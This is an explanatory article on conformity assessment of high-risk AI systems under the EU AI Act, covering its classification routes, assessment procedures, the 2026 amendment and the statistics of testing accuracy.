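# Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems, and how it differs from AI ethics, privacy and risk-management assessments

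## What is a conformity assessment, and which AI systems need one?

A conformity assessment checks whether something meets requirements set in advance. Manufacturers and inspectors have long carried out such checks on toys, lifts and medical devices, and the European Union now applies the method to artificial intelligence. Under its AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, providers of AI systems classed as "high-risk" will have to complete a conformity assessment before releasing them. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name.

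The legal definition of conformity assessment predates the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a product, process, service, system, person or body fulfils "specified requirements". Someone else has already set those requirements, and the assessor checks whether they are met, not whether a different product would be better. Because the definition covers organisations as well as products, an assessor under the AI Act examines both how a provider manages design and testing and the finished system.

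Different parties can carry out a conformity assessment. When a toymaker tests a toy in its own laboratory, that is first-party assessment. A supermarket chain may also test samples before ordering the toy, which is second-party assessment because the chain is the customer. In third-party assessment, an independent body that neither makes nor buys the toy does the testing. EU product law leaves second-party assessment up to customers. It relies on makers to assess their own products and, where the danger is greater, on notified bodies, which are independent assessment organisations designated by member states. For example, many toys are sold on the basis of the toymaker's own assessment, but the assessment of a new lift always involves a notified body.

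### How EU product law works

Parliament and Council write broad "essential requirements" into a law on a type of product. A toy for children under three, for instance, must not shed pieces that a child could choke on. Experts in the European standards organisations then supply the technical detail. Under the toy standard EN 71-1, a loose piece fails if it fits entirely inside a cylinder of fixed dimensions.

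A toymaker may prove the toy safe without following the standard, but following it brings a legal advantage. Once the Commission has cited such a "harmonised standard" in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a toy that meets it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

The manufacturer or a notified body then carries out the assessment. If the result is good, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement rather than an official seal of approval. The European Parliament and Council's 2008 regulation allows only the manufacturer or its authorised representative to affix it, and by affixing it the manufacturer "takes responsibility for the conformity of the product". Public authorities mostly become involved later,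 when market surveillance inspectors check products already on sale. The process therefore relies heavily on the manufacturer's declaration, even where an outside body has examined part of the evidence.

This arrangement is known as the New Legislative Framework. It dates from 2008, when the EU adopted a set of reference provisions for all its product laws, together with rules on accreditation (EPRS, the European Parliament's research service, 2026). The provisions include eight model assessment procedures, lettered A to H, and most of the sectoral laws take their procedures from these. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) work at the German Accreditation Body, which vets the competence of assessors in Germany. Their paper, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, traces how the AI Act came to build on the New Legislative Framework. The Commission wanted the maker of a product containing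 AI to go through one assessment instead of two, which was feasible only if the AI rules had the same structure as the product rules.

An AI provider will therefore follow the same steps as a toymaker, including the declaration and the CE mark. These steps suit AI less well because product law developed around physical safety, where a simple test like the toymaker's cylinder can settle the matter. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, and no test that simple exists for those.

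### High-risk through a product

Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. The AI Act bans some practices, and providers can market lower-risk systems without one. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

One route, in Article 6(1), runs through existing product law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on toys, lifts, medical devices, radio equipment, vehicles and other products. An AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions together:

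- it is a safety component of a product under one of those laws, or is itself such a product; and
- the law in question requires a third-party conformity assessment for that product.

An AI system that keeps lift doors from closing on a passenger would qualify as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

Jacobs and colleagues criticise the second condition because it relies on older laws' classifications of how dangerous a product is, which do not account for any risk AI adds. Adding AI to a product that never needed third-party assessment may make it riskier, yet the AI is still not classed as high-risk. They give the example of custom-made software that informs treatment decisions. Such software can belong to the highest class of medical device because a wrong decision may kill. But if it is not implantable, medical device law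 does not require third-party assessment, so Article 6(1) does not apply.

The objection has merit, especially because the AI Act's recitals acknowledge that AI may bring risks that sectoral law does not address. Legislators can close such gaps sector by sector, as they did in the 2023 Machinery Regulation, which requires third-party assessment for machine-learning components that ensure safety functions and have "self-evolving behaviour". But this approach depends on somebody noticing each gap.

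The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this route in several places. The largest change is to the definition of "safety component". The old definition covered a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property, but it did not explain "safety function". Under the new definition, a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control do not count.

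In the lift example, software that predicts where passengers are waiting, so as to shorten the queue, optimises performance and is not a safety component. The door sensor still is. Software that adjusts the lift's speed purely to save electricity may also be one, depending on what happens when it fails. This is because the European Parliament and Council kept the part of the definition that covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its maker built it for. The narrowing therefore mainly removes useful systems whose failure would be harmless. How many systems that is will depend on how seriously providers consider failure, since they make the first assessment.

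The amendment also excludes products that need a third-party assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. It moves machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already covered vehicles and aircraft. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to Section A products as part of their ordinary assessment, although the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where equivalent sectoral rules may replace some of these requirements. For Section B products, they apply only through changes to the sectoral law. The Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

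### High-risk through a listed use

The other route, in Article 6(2), depends on what a system is used for, not on product law. Annex III lists the relevant uses in eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment and the management of workers; access to essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's examples include exam scoring, software that sorts CVs for recruiters, and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. Annex III names particular uses within each area, so timetabling software is not high-risk just because a school uses it.

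An AI system can be classed as high-risk without needing a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues explain that providers in every listed area except biometrics assess their own systems, with no notified body involved. The label "high-risk" describes the stakes, and readers can infer little from it about who has assessed the system.

Article 6(3) lets some listed systems out again. A system in one of the eight areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Act ties this to four situations: the system

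- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work a human has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human judgement unless a human properly reviews it; or
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

A tool that converts scanned CVs into a uniform format would probably qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks the applicants would not. A system that profiles people (evaluates their personal characteristics by automated means) can never qualify.

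The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council removed the requirement to include a short summary of the grounds in the register entry, though providers must still state which of the four situations they rely on. Outsiders can therefore see which situation a provider claims, but the entry no longer has to explain why it applies. This self-assessment comes before any conformity assessment, so a provider that wrongly concludes it is exempt may never carry one out.

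### What the system has to meet

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council describe them as addressing risks specific to AI, among them bias, unpredictable behaviour, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. In brief:

- Article 9, risk management: throughout the system's life, the provider identifies, evaluates and reduces foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
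- Article 10, data: the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: before release the provider draws up a file from which authorities and notified bodies can judge compliance.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system automatically logs events while it runs.
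- Article 13, transparency: deployers, the organisations that use the system, get instructions that cover its capabilities and limits.
- Article 14, human oversight: people must be able to monitor the system in use, override it and stop it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system performs at an appropriate and consistent level and withstands errors and attacks.

These are essential requirements in the product-law sense, and they contain hardly any numbers. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no maximum error rate for a CV sorter, for example. Someone has to define measurable tests, like the cylinder used to check toys for small parts, and that explains much of the delay that followed.

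### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, no provider yet has to meet these requirements. The original AI Act would have applied them to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus pushed both dates back:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Article 6(2), Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
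| Regulated products (Article 6(1), Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council signed the amending regulation on 8 July 2026. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and the postponement entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines. (EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May, which does not match the Official Journal.) Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the rules, with an exception for public authorities, unless their design changes significantly.

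The legislators gave two main reasons. The first was that the standards were late. According to EPRS, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed both that deadline and the Commission's extension to August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had come out.

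The original timetable for the AI standards looks optimistic in hindsight. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average to develop, and in October 2026 it proposed reforms to cut that to four. The AI request allowed less than two years. At the average pace, work that began in May 2023 would finish in the spring of 2029, after both of the new dates. The AI work may well go faster than average, but the comparison suggests that the original deadline was more unusual than the delay.

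The other reason was that member states were slow to set up national supervisory authorities and arrangements for designating notified bodies. A provider that needed a notified body could have faced a legal deadline with no such body to apply to.

The new dates are fixed and, under the amendment, do not depend on when the standards are finished. The European Parliament and Council ask the Commission to have standards, guidance and other support ready in time. If the standards are late again, the duties will still apply, and unless the Commission adopts its own technical rules, known as common specifications, providers will have to show conformity without the presumption that comes from following a harmonised standard.

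The same AI system may also undergo other kinds of assessment. In a risk-management assessment, an organisation considers what could go wrong, how likely and how serious that would be, and how much of the risk it is prepared to accept. In a privacy assessment, it considers what the use of personal data could do to the people concerned, and whether that use is necessary and proportionate. In an ethics assessment, assessors use principles such as fairness and autonomy to judge whether anyone ought to build or use the system in this way at all, usually with no legal threshold for passing.

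## What happens before a high-risk system can be sold or used?

Before a provider releases a high-risk system, it must work out which assessment procedure applies under Article 43 of the AI Act, complete that procedure, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark. Most systems with a listed use also need an entry in an EU register. The choice of procedure matters most because on one route the provider checks everything itself, while on another an outside assessor can ask for the training data.

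### Choosing the procedure

A provider can work through Article 43 as a series of questions, in this order:

1. Is the system a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts or medical devices? If so, the provider follows the procedure in that law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it.
2. If not, is it one of the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III? Then the route depends on standards. A provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 may choose between internal control (Annex VI) and assessment by a notified body (Annex VII). A provider that has applied them only in part, or has none to apply, must go to a notified body.
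3. Does it have one of the other listed uses, in points 2 to 8 of Annex III? Then the provider uses internal control.

The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the full rules for listed uses, but its paragraph on regulated products predates the 2026 amendment.

The order of the questions matters because some systems fit both lists. For example, software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is listed in Annex III and is often also a medical device. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the product procedure then applies, so the software's maker cannot use internal control if medical device law requires a notified body.

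The provider of a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates uses internal control, which means it assesses the system itself. This route applies because recruitment is listed in point 4 of Annex III, the tool is not biometric, and no product law in Section A of Annex I covers it. The provider may hire an outside auditor for reassurance, but the audit would not replace its own assessment. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to recruitment and the other listed uses through secondary legislation. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

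The second system consists of cameras at a football ground that compare the faces of arriving spectators with photographs of banned supporters. This is remote biometric identification, so the assessment route depends on standards for the system itself. None had been published by October 2026, so the camera company needs a notified body. The AI Act standard that does exist, EN 18286, applies to a duty on the organisation under Article 17. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers a provider's quality management system, meaning the policies and procedures by which the provider controls design, testing, data and monitoring. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision.

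The company can normally choose any notified body. If the police were going to run the cameras, the market surveillance authority would act as the notified body instead. If the company had built the system on its own general-purpose AI model, it would apply to the Commission, which has been responsible for such assessments since the amendment. The Commission would pass the work to a notified body, and the company would pay for it.

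AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, illustrates the biometric route with a system that records attendance at work. The route applies to this system only if the cameras recognise staff as they walk past. Annex III excludes verification, such as when an employee presents her face at a terminal to confirm who she is.

The third system is software that marks suspected tumours on CT scans. It is a medical device in its own right, so the maker follows the medical device procedure. Rule 11 of the Medical Devices Regulation puts diagnostic software in at least class IIa, so a notified body takes part. According to Jacobs and colleagues, a device in class III, the highest, can be assessed either through its QMS and technical documentation or through an examination of a representative device followed by checks that production conforms to it. Software makers have little reason to prefer the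 second option, since copies of a program don't vary the way manufactured parts do. Either way, the notified body checks the software against the AI Act's requirements as well as the medical ones.

### Internal control, step by step

Under Annex VI of the Act, the provider makes three checks. It first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, which lists 13 subjects, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of management. At the company behind the CV tool, a reviewer might ask whether there is a written procedure for removing duplicate applications from the training data, and who approves a new version. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended the option to meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies.

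Next the provider examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. In AESIA's routine, the provider collects the file, checks that it addresses every requirement, assesses each one by suitable means, and records the assessment. A reviewer can assess the instructions for recruiters by reading them, but to assess bias she needs test results, such as the shares of well-qualified women and well-qualified men whom the tool ranks too low. AESIA mentions trials and tests at this stage, but Annex VI obliges the provider only to examine the information in the file, so a provider may rely on tests it ran during development.

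In the remaining check, the provider verifies that the design and development process, and the arrangements for monitoring the system after release, are consistent with the documentation. Suppose the documentation contains results from a bias test on version 2.1, but the developers have since retrained the model and the company is about to sell version 2.3. The documentation then describes a different system, even if every figure in it is correct. AESIA recommends giving this check to qualified staff who know the system.

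A provider could complete all three checks and discover that its tool fails, so AESIA is too generous when it says that the assessment counts as carried out and passed once the provider has taken these actions. Nobody else judges the result or issues a certificate or a refusal. The provider keeps its records in case the market surveillance authority asks for them.

### Assessment by a notified body

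Under Annex VII an assessor also examines the organisation and the file, but this assessor is an outsider who can refuse approval. The procedure, set out on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, begins with an application. The camera company lists every AI system that its QMS covers, supplies the technical documentation for each, and describes how it keeps the QMS effective. It also declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which stops it from applying to several and keeping the most lenient decision.

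The notified body then audits the QMS against Article 17 and sends the company its decision, with reasons. If the company later wants to change the QMS or extend it to another AI system, the notified body decides whether the approval is still valid.

A separate application covers the cameras. The notified body examines the technical documentation and, where its task requires it, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. This access could make a great difference for face recognition, because the company may write in its file that the training photographs represent the people who attend matches, but an assessor can count how many of them show older women or people with dark skin.

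If the file leaves doubts, the notified body can demand more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate ones itself. For instance, it might send volunteers through the turnstiles on a wet evening under floodlights and count the false matches. Annex VII contains no rules on how many volunteers would be enough, or on how thoroughly an auditor should examine the company's records. A draft standard, prEN 18285, should supply some of these rules. VDE's *Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes it as covering the types of evidence for each requirement, the depth of audits, and sampling.

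The notified body may inspect the training and trained models, including their parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity. It must give reasons for its request, and its access is subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets. An assessor can still learn a lot by feeding images to the system and recording the matches, so this restriction is probably milder than it sounds. It could matter more when tests reveal a pattern of errors that the assessor cannot explain without inspecting the model.

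The procedure ends with the notified body issuing or refusing a certificate. The certificate identifies the system, states the notified body's conclusions and may attach conditions. Under Article 44, it lasts at most four years for a listed use and five for a regulated product, and the provider can apply to renew it. If the notified body refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. If it refuses because of the training data, it must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. For other failures, AESIA notes, the provider can appeal, or can change the system or the documentation and apply again.

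After issuing the certificate, the notified body carries out periodic audits, has access to the premises where developers design and test the system, and can run further tests if it sees a need.

The length of this process is uncertain because notified bodies have no record of AI Act assessments to go by. AESIA reports that medical device assessments in Spain used to take 6 to 12 months on average and now take up to 18, and that notified bodies often turn down an initial application until the manufacturer has corrected obvious deficiencies. If biometric assessments took 12 months, a company wanting to launch a new system on 2 December 2027, when the duties for listed uses begin, would have had to apply by the start of December 2026. If they took 18 months, it would have had to apply in June 2026, before the amendment moved the date. The timing is less pressing for systems already on the market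 by then, and even those meant for public authorities have until August 2030.

### Declaration, CE mark and registration

After a successful assessment, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it available to the authorities for ten years. In the declaration, the provider identifies the system, states that it complies with the AI Act, and names any harmonised standards relied on and any notified body that took part. If the system processes personal data, the provider must also declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. If a product falls under several EU laws, as the tumour software does, its maker signs a single declaration for all of them.

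The declaration doesn't settle liability. Jacobs and colleagues warn providers that the CE mark doesn't protect them from product liability claims, and that a completed assessment often won't prove that a product meets every mandatory safety requirement.

The CE mark comes next. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it covers the requirements of the AI Act and of any other EU product law that requires the mark. For software without a physical product, the provider uses a digital mark, which users must be able to find easily in the interface or through a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part, its identification number accompanies the mark. The football cameras' mark will therefore carry a number, unlike the CV tool's, so an informed buyer can tell which route each system took.

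Registration applies to listed uses, not to regulated products. The maker of the CV tool enters itself and the tool in the EU database, along with a description of the tool's purpose, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. The public can read all of this. The camera company does the same, but if it supplied the cameras for law enforcement, its entry would go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain authorities can read. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure register with national authorities instead. The tumour software is not entered in the AI database, although medical device law has its own register.

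### Release before the assessment is complete

In an emergency, a provider may be able to release a system before finishing the assessment. The *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists this under "exceptional cases". Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority may authorise a particular system on its own country's territory only for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructure assets. After an earthquake, for example, it might authorise a new system that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The authorisation lasts for a limited time, during which the provider must complete the assessment without undue delay.

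The authority can grant an Article 46 exemption from the procedure only if it concludes that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. This is awkward because the authority must judge compliance before the assessment that would normally support that judgement. The other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object.

In an urgent situation, such as an imminent threat to people's lives, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system first and ask for authorisation during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must immediately stop using the system and discard everything it produced. The maker of the tumour software can't use any of these exceptions, because for regulated products only the exceptions in the product law itself apply.

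### The modules in product law

The eight model procedures behind most of the product laws, set out in Decision 768/2008, are known as modules. (Medical devices have procedures of their own.) Each module is a building block, and a law may require one of them alone or two in combination:

| Module | Who checks what |
|---|---|
| A | The manufacturer checks design and production itself |
| B | A notified body examines the design, usually with a specimen of the product |
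| C | The manufacturer ensures that production matches the type approved under B |
| D | A notified body audits the quality system for production |
| E | A notified body audits the quality system for final inspection and testing |
| F | A notified body checks the finished products, one by one or by sample |
| G | A notified body examines a single, individually made product |
| H | A notified body audits the quality system for design, production and testing |

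Several modules have variants. Under H1, for instance, the notified body examines the product's design as well as auditing the quality system.

Jacobs and colleagues read the AI Act together with the Section A laws to find out which of these procedures an AI system might go through. They built a large table of every procedure against every product category and marked each combination that the laws permit. This method shows which procedures manufacturers may choose, but it can't show which ones they do choose or how well any of them works on AI.

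All eight modules appear in the table. H1 is the closest to Annex VII, but Jacobs and colleagues found it only in the laws on lifts and cableways. Makers of other products can often choose routes in which nobody audits their quality system. For example, a motorcyclist's airbag vest that uses AI to detect a fall is protective equipment of the middle risk category, so it goes through modules B and C. A notified body examines the design and a sample vest, and the manufacturer then oversees production on its own.

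For a conventional vest that may be adequate, because the thousandth copy should behave like the first. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this assumption does not hold for AI. A system that continues to learn can get worse after the inspection, and an opaque model may behave in ways that no single inspection would reveal. An assessor therefore needs to know how the company monitors the system and responds to surprises, and must return to check whether it does so in practice.

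### What the 2026 amendment changed

The journal accepted the article in March 2026, four months before the European Parliament and Council signed the amendment. The amendment does more to address the article's objection about missing audits than any of its other objections. Under the new Article 43(3), the assessment of a high-risk system in a regulated product must also cover the QMS, and the rules of Annex VII on auditing and surveillance apply. A notified body that examines the airbag vest will also have to audit the manufacturer's AI procedures and return periodically. The legislators call this a "technical correction", but the change is more substantial than that term suggests. Manufacturers that already have a quality system under product law can add the AI elements to it. The Commission may still relax the QMS duty for particular products, but only where product law protects people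 equally well.

Jacobs and colleagues also feared that the Commission's original proposal would create a new gap, because it added the QMS audit but deleted the assessor's powers to see data sets, order tests and inspect the model. For a product under module H, a notified body could then have approved the organisation without examining the AI. The legislators kept those powers, so the gap did not arise.

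A weakness remains where product law lets manufacturers assess their own products. A toymaker may do so if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements for toys. It is therefore unclear from the general rule whether a ride-on toy with AI-controlled brakes counts as high-risk, since the law doesn't strictly oblige its maker to use a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues concluded that it does, because the AI Act contains a special rule for such products that would otherwise be pointless. The amendment supports their reading because it keeps the special rule and adds that high-risk status does not take away the manufacturer's choice of procedure.

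Under that rule, the toymaker may assess itself only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. AESIA observed in December 2025 that no such standards existed, so an AI toy would need a notified body even if toy law allowed self-assessment. The standard published since then, on the QMS, does not change this. But under a new sentence in the amended paragraph, manufacturers need not choose third-party assessment "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system". If the AI standards are still incomplete in August 2028, toymakers could cite that sentence to avoid a notified body. The condition about standards ought to prevail, since it would otherwise have no effect, but the wording leaves room for dispute. Once the standards exist, a toymaker that follows them can do without a notified body, and presumably also without the external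 QMS audit that the legislators have just introduced.

The amendment leaves most custom-made medical devices outside the high-risk class, because they need no notified body. The new Article 43(3) does not change this, because it applies only to systems that are already high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues want this corrected urgently. The gap is probably small for now, because medical device law reserves the term "custom-made" for devices made to a written prescription for one particular patient, and excludes mass-produced ones. Tumour software that a company sells to hospitals is therefore not custom-made, but software built around one patient's data might be. Such software could become more common if personalised medicine develops as its supporters hope.

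Their broader objection, that the AI Act borrows its risk classes from laws written to address other dangers, also still holds. If anything, the legislators moved further from resolving it when they narrowed the definition of a safety component. They improved the assessment of high-risk systems, but this doesn't help with products that are never classified as high-risk.

They did not change Annex VI either. Jacobs and colleagues point out that under internal control the quality management system is assessed only once, with no equivalent of the notified body's return visits. The makers of CV-screening tools, exam-scoring software and credit-scoring systems must monitor their products after release, but no outside assessor has to check regularly that they do.

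### Machinery under its own regulation

The AI Act's assessment procedures no longer apply to machinery, which has moved to Section B of Annex I, and manufacturers will follow the Machinery Regulation alone. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation by August 2028. These must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and the Act's duties on the QMS, record-keeping, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will have a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation.

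A notified body will often be involved anyway when a warehouse robot has a machine-learning component that stops it from hitting people. The Machinery Regulation requires one for safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and the table by Jacobs and colleagues lists three options for the manufacturer: modules B and C together, module G, or module H. A notified body audits the quality system only under module H.

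Machinery may therefore again go without an audit of the QMS. The legislators told the Commission to carry over the duty to have a QMS, but not the new Article 43(3), under which a notified body audits the QMS and returns to check on it. A notified body working under module B might still ask for evidence of the QMS, if the Commission words the new requirements that way, but modules B and C would not require it to return. Its powers over data sets and models come from Annex VII, so they no longer extend to machinery either. The Commission must ensure protection "consistent with" the AI Act, and the text it adopts will determine whether it can do so by adding requirements without also changing the procedures.

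## How is a legal requirement turned into a test?

Whichever procedure a provider follows, someone has to decide whether the system is accurate and robust enough. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of both but gives no figure. The assessor therefore has to break the requirement into smaller questions, find a way to answer each, and decide which answers count as a pass. Researchers have worked out the questions and methods in some detail, but setting the pass mark is harder and, for now, mostly up to the provider.

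### From an article to a piece of evidence

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, mapped the Act's requirements to concrete checks. They sorted the requirements under 11 headings, divided those into 48 sub-requirements, and attached 66 verification activities. Most of the activities come from international standards, data protection law and a manual for auditors. Where these sources were too vague, they used the scientific literature.

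Each activity is either a control or a test. In a control, the assessor checks for a procedure, document or safeguard, such as a way for a human to take over. In a test, someone measures how the system behaves or what the data contain. The map also records whether the activity concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the finished product.

The researchers tried the map on software that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is testing, which looks for cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. For robustness, the path from article to evidence runs like this:

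1. Article 15 requires the system to withstand attempts to manipulate it.
2. The map turns this into a sub-requirement, "robustness to attacks".
3. The matching activity is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail.
4. At Scania, testers used synthetic attacks, including manipulated timing messages.
5. The developers log the results, and record known gaps in the data, such as having few examples of rare timing attacks.

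An assessor can follow this path back from a line in a log to the article it is meant to satisfy, which is useful because a technical file may run to hundreds of pages. But the assessor cannot tell from it whether the software passes, because nothing in it sets the share of attacks that the software must catch. Many of the other Scania entries are instructions for later work, not results. The AI Act's requirements would also apply to this software only through changes to vehicle law. The case demonstrates a method, but Scania could not rely on it as an assessment.

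The researchers label 53 of the 66 activities as controls and only 13 as tests. A company could in principle pass every control with a system that performs badly. Some of the controls also go further than the Act, which does not, for example, require providers to appoint an independent ethics committee. Buscemi and colleagues present the map as a shared vocabulary that others can adapt, and it is more useful for that purpose than as a compliance checklist.

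### How a useless system can be 99% accurate

Accuracy is harder to test than it looks, because a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a system works well. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of an app advertised as detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

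If a condition affects 1% of people, then among 10,000 people, 100 have it and 9,900 do not. A program that answers "no" every time is right 9,900 times, so its accuracy is 99%, but it misses all 100 people who have the condition.

Now take a classifier that detects 90% of the people who have the condition (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it |
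|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,405 |

It gives the right answer for 90 + 9,405 people, so its accuracy is just under 95%, lower than that of the program that finds nobody. It also flags 585 people to find 90, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct (its precision). Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. A second look at a mole is worth it to find a cancer, but a false accusation of benefit fraud is serious for the person accused.

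Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the Commission, in its request for standards, defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform its intended task and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. Annex IV also requires the provider to state in the technical documentation which metrics it used, justify them, and report accuracy for the particular groups on whom the system will be used. A provider that documented only a figure of 99% would have trouble justifying it.

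### How many cases a test needs

A second difficulty is that test sets often contain few of the cases that matter. If 1,000 people take part in a trial of the classifier, about ten of them will have the condition. If it detects nine of the ten, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 56% to almost 100%. If it detected 90 out of 100 people with the condition, the interval would narrow to between 82% and 95%. The provider of the first trial can truthfully write "tested on 1,000 people", although only the ten with the condition count towards the estimate of sensitivity.

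Manufacturing engineers have a formula for this problem. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, discuss it for AI that inspects high-risk medical devices, such as heart valves, on the production line. Say the manufacturer wants 95% confidence that the AI detects at least 99% of defects. If the true detection rate were exactly 99%, the chance of detecting *n* defects in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*. The manufacturer needs an *n* large enough to push that chance down to 5%:

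*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

So the test needs 299 defective items, and the AI must catch every one. For the condition that affects 1% of people, a random sample would need about 29,900 people to include 299 cases.

Few developers have the resources for that, so they usually add positive cases. Zanon Diaz and colleagues cite industry practice in which a quarter to a half of the test items are defective, with artificial defects used where real ones are lacking. This gives a better estimate of sensitivity but makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. If half the people in the test set were ill, about 95% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct, compared with 15% in the general population. An assessor who doesn't know the make-up of the test set can't tell which of these situations a reported figure describes.

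According to Zanon Diaz and colleagues, the Act is compatible with this kind of statistical validation but sets no thresholds. The 95% and 99% figures are typical industry values for high-risk inspections.

### The choices left to the developer

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices a developer must make before calling a system accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the pass mark. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is a technical decision that includes a judgement about acceptable harm.

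The balance between metrics is the easiest to show in numbers. Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer sets the threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose the developer of the classifier above lowers the threshold so that it finds 98 of the 100 people with the condition but wrongly flags 15% of the others. It now misses two people instead of ten, but raises 990 more false alarms, or about 124 for each extra person found. Statistics can't settle whether that is too many. It might be a good exchange if the condition is melanoma, but it probably isn't if each false alarm leads to surgery.

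A developer can try to settle the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms by fixing their relative weights. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. The F-score, a popular alternative, combines sensitivity and precision in one figure. It also contains a weighting, but an outsider will struggle to recover it from the result. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting the metrics separately. This seems right for a conformity assessment in particular, because someone else has to check the reasoning.

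Developers make less visible choices when they measure a system's performance. A test set with the right proportions of women and of black people may still include hardly any black women. If several photographs come from the same patient, it may be better to put them all in either the training set or the test set, so that the result reflects performance on new patients, but this makes it harder to balance the photographs in other respects.

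The test still needs a pass mark. One obvious standard is the performance of a human doing the same job, but developers then have to choose between, say, the average dermatologist and the best one. The pass mark also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that an AI replacing specialists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients would have to outperform the specialists, while a less accurate one might be acceptable as an addition to ordinary visits to a family doctor.

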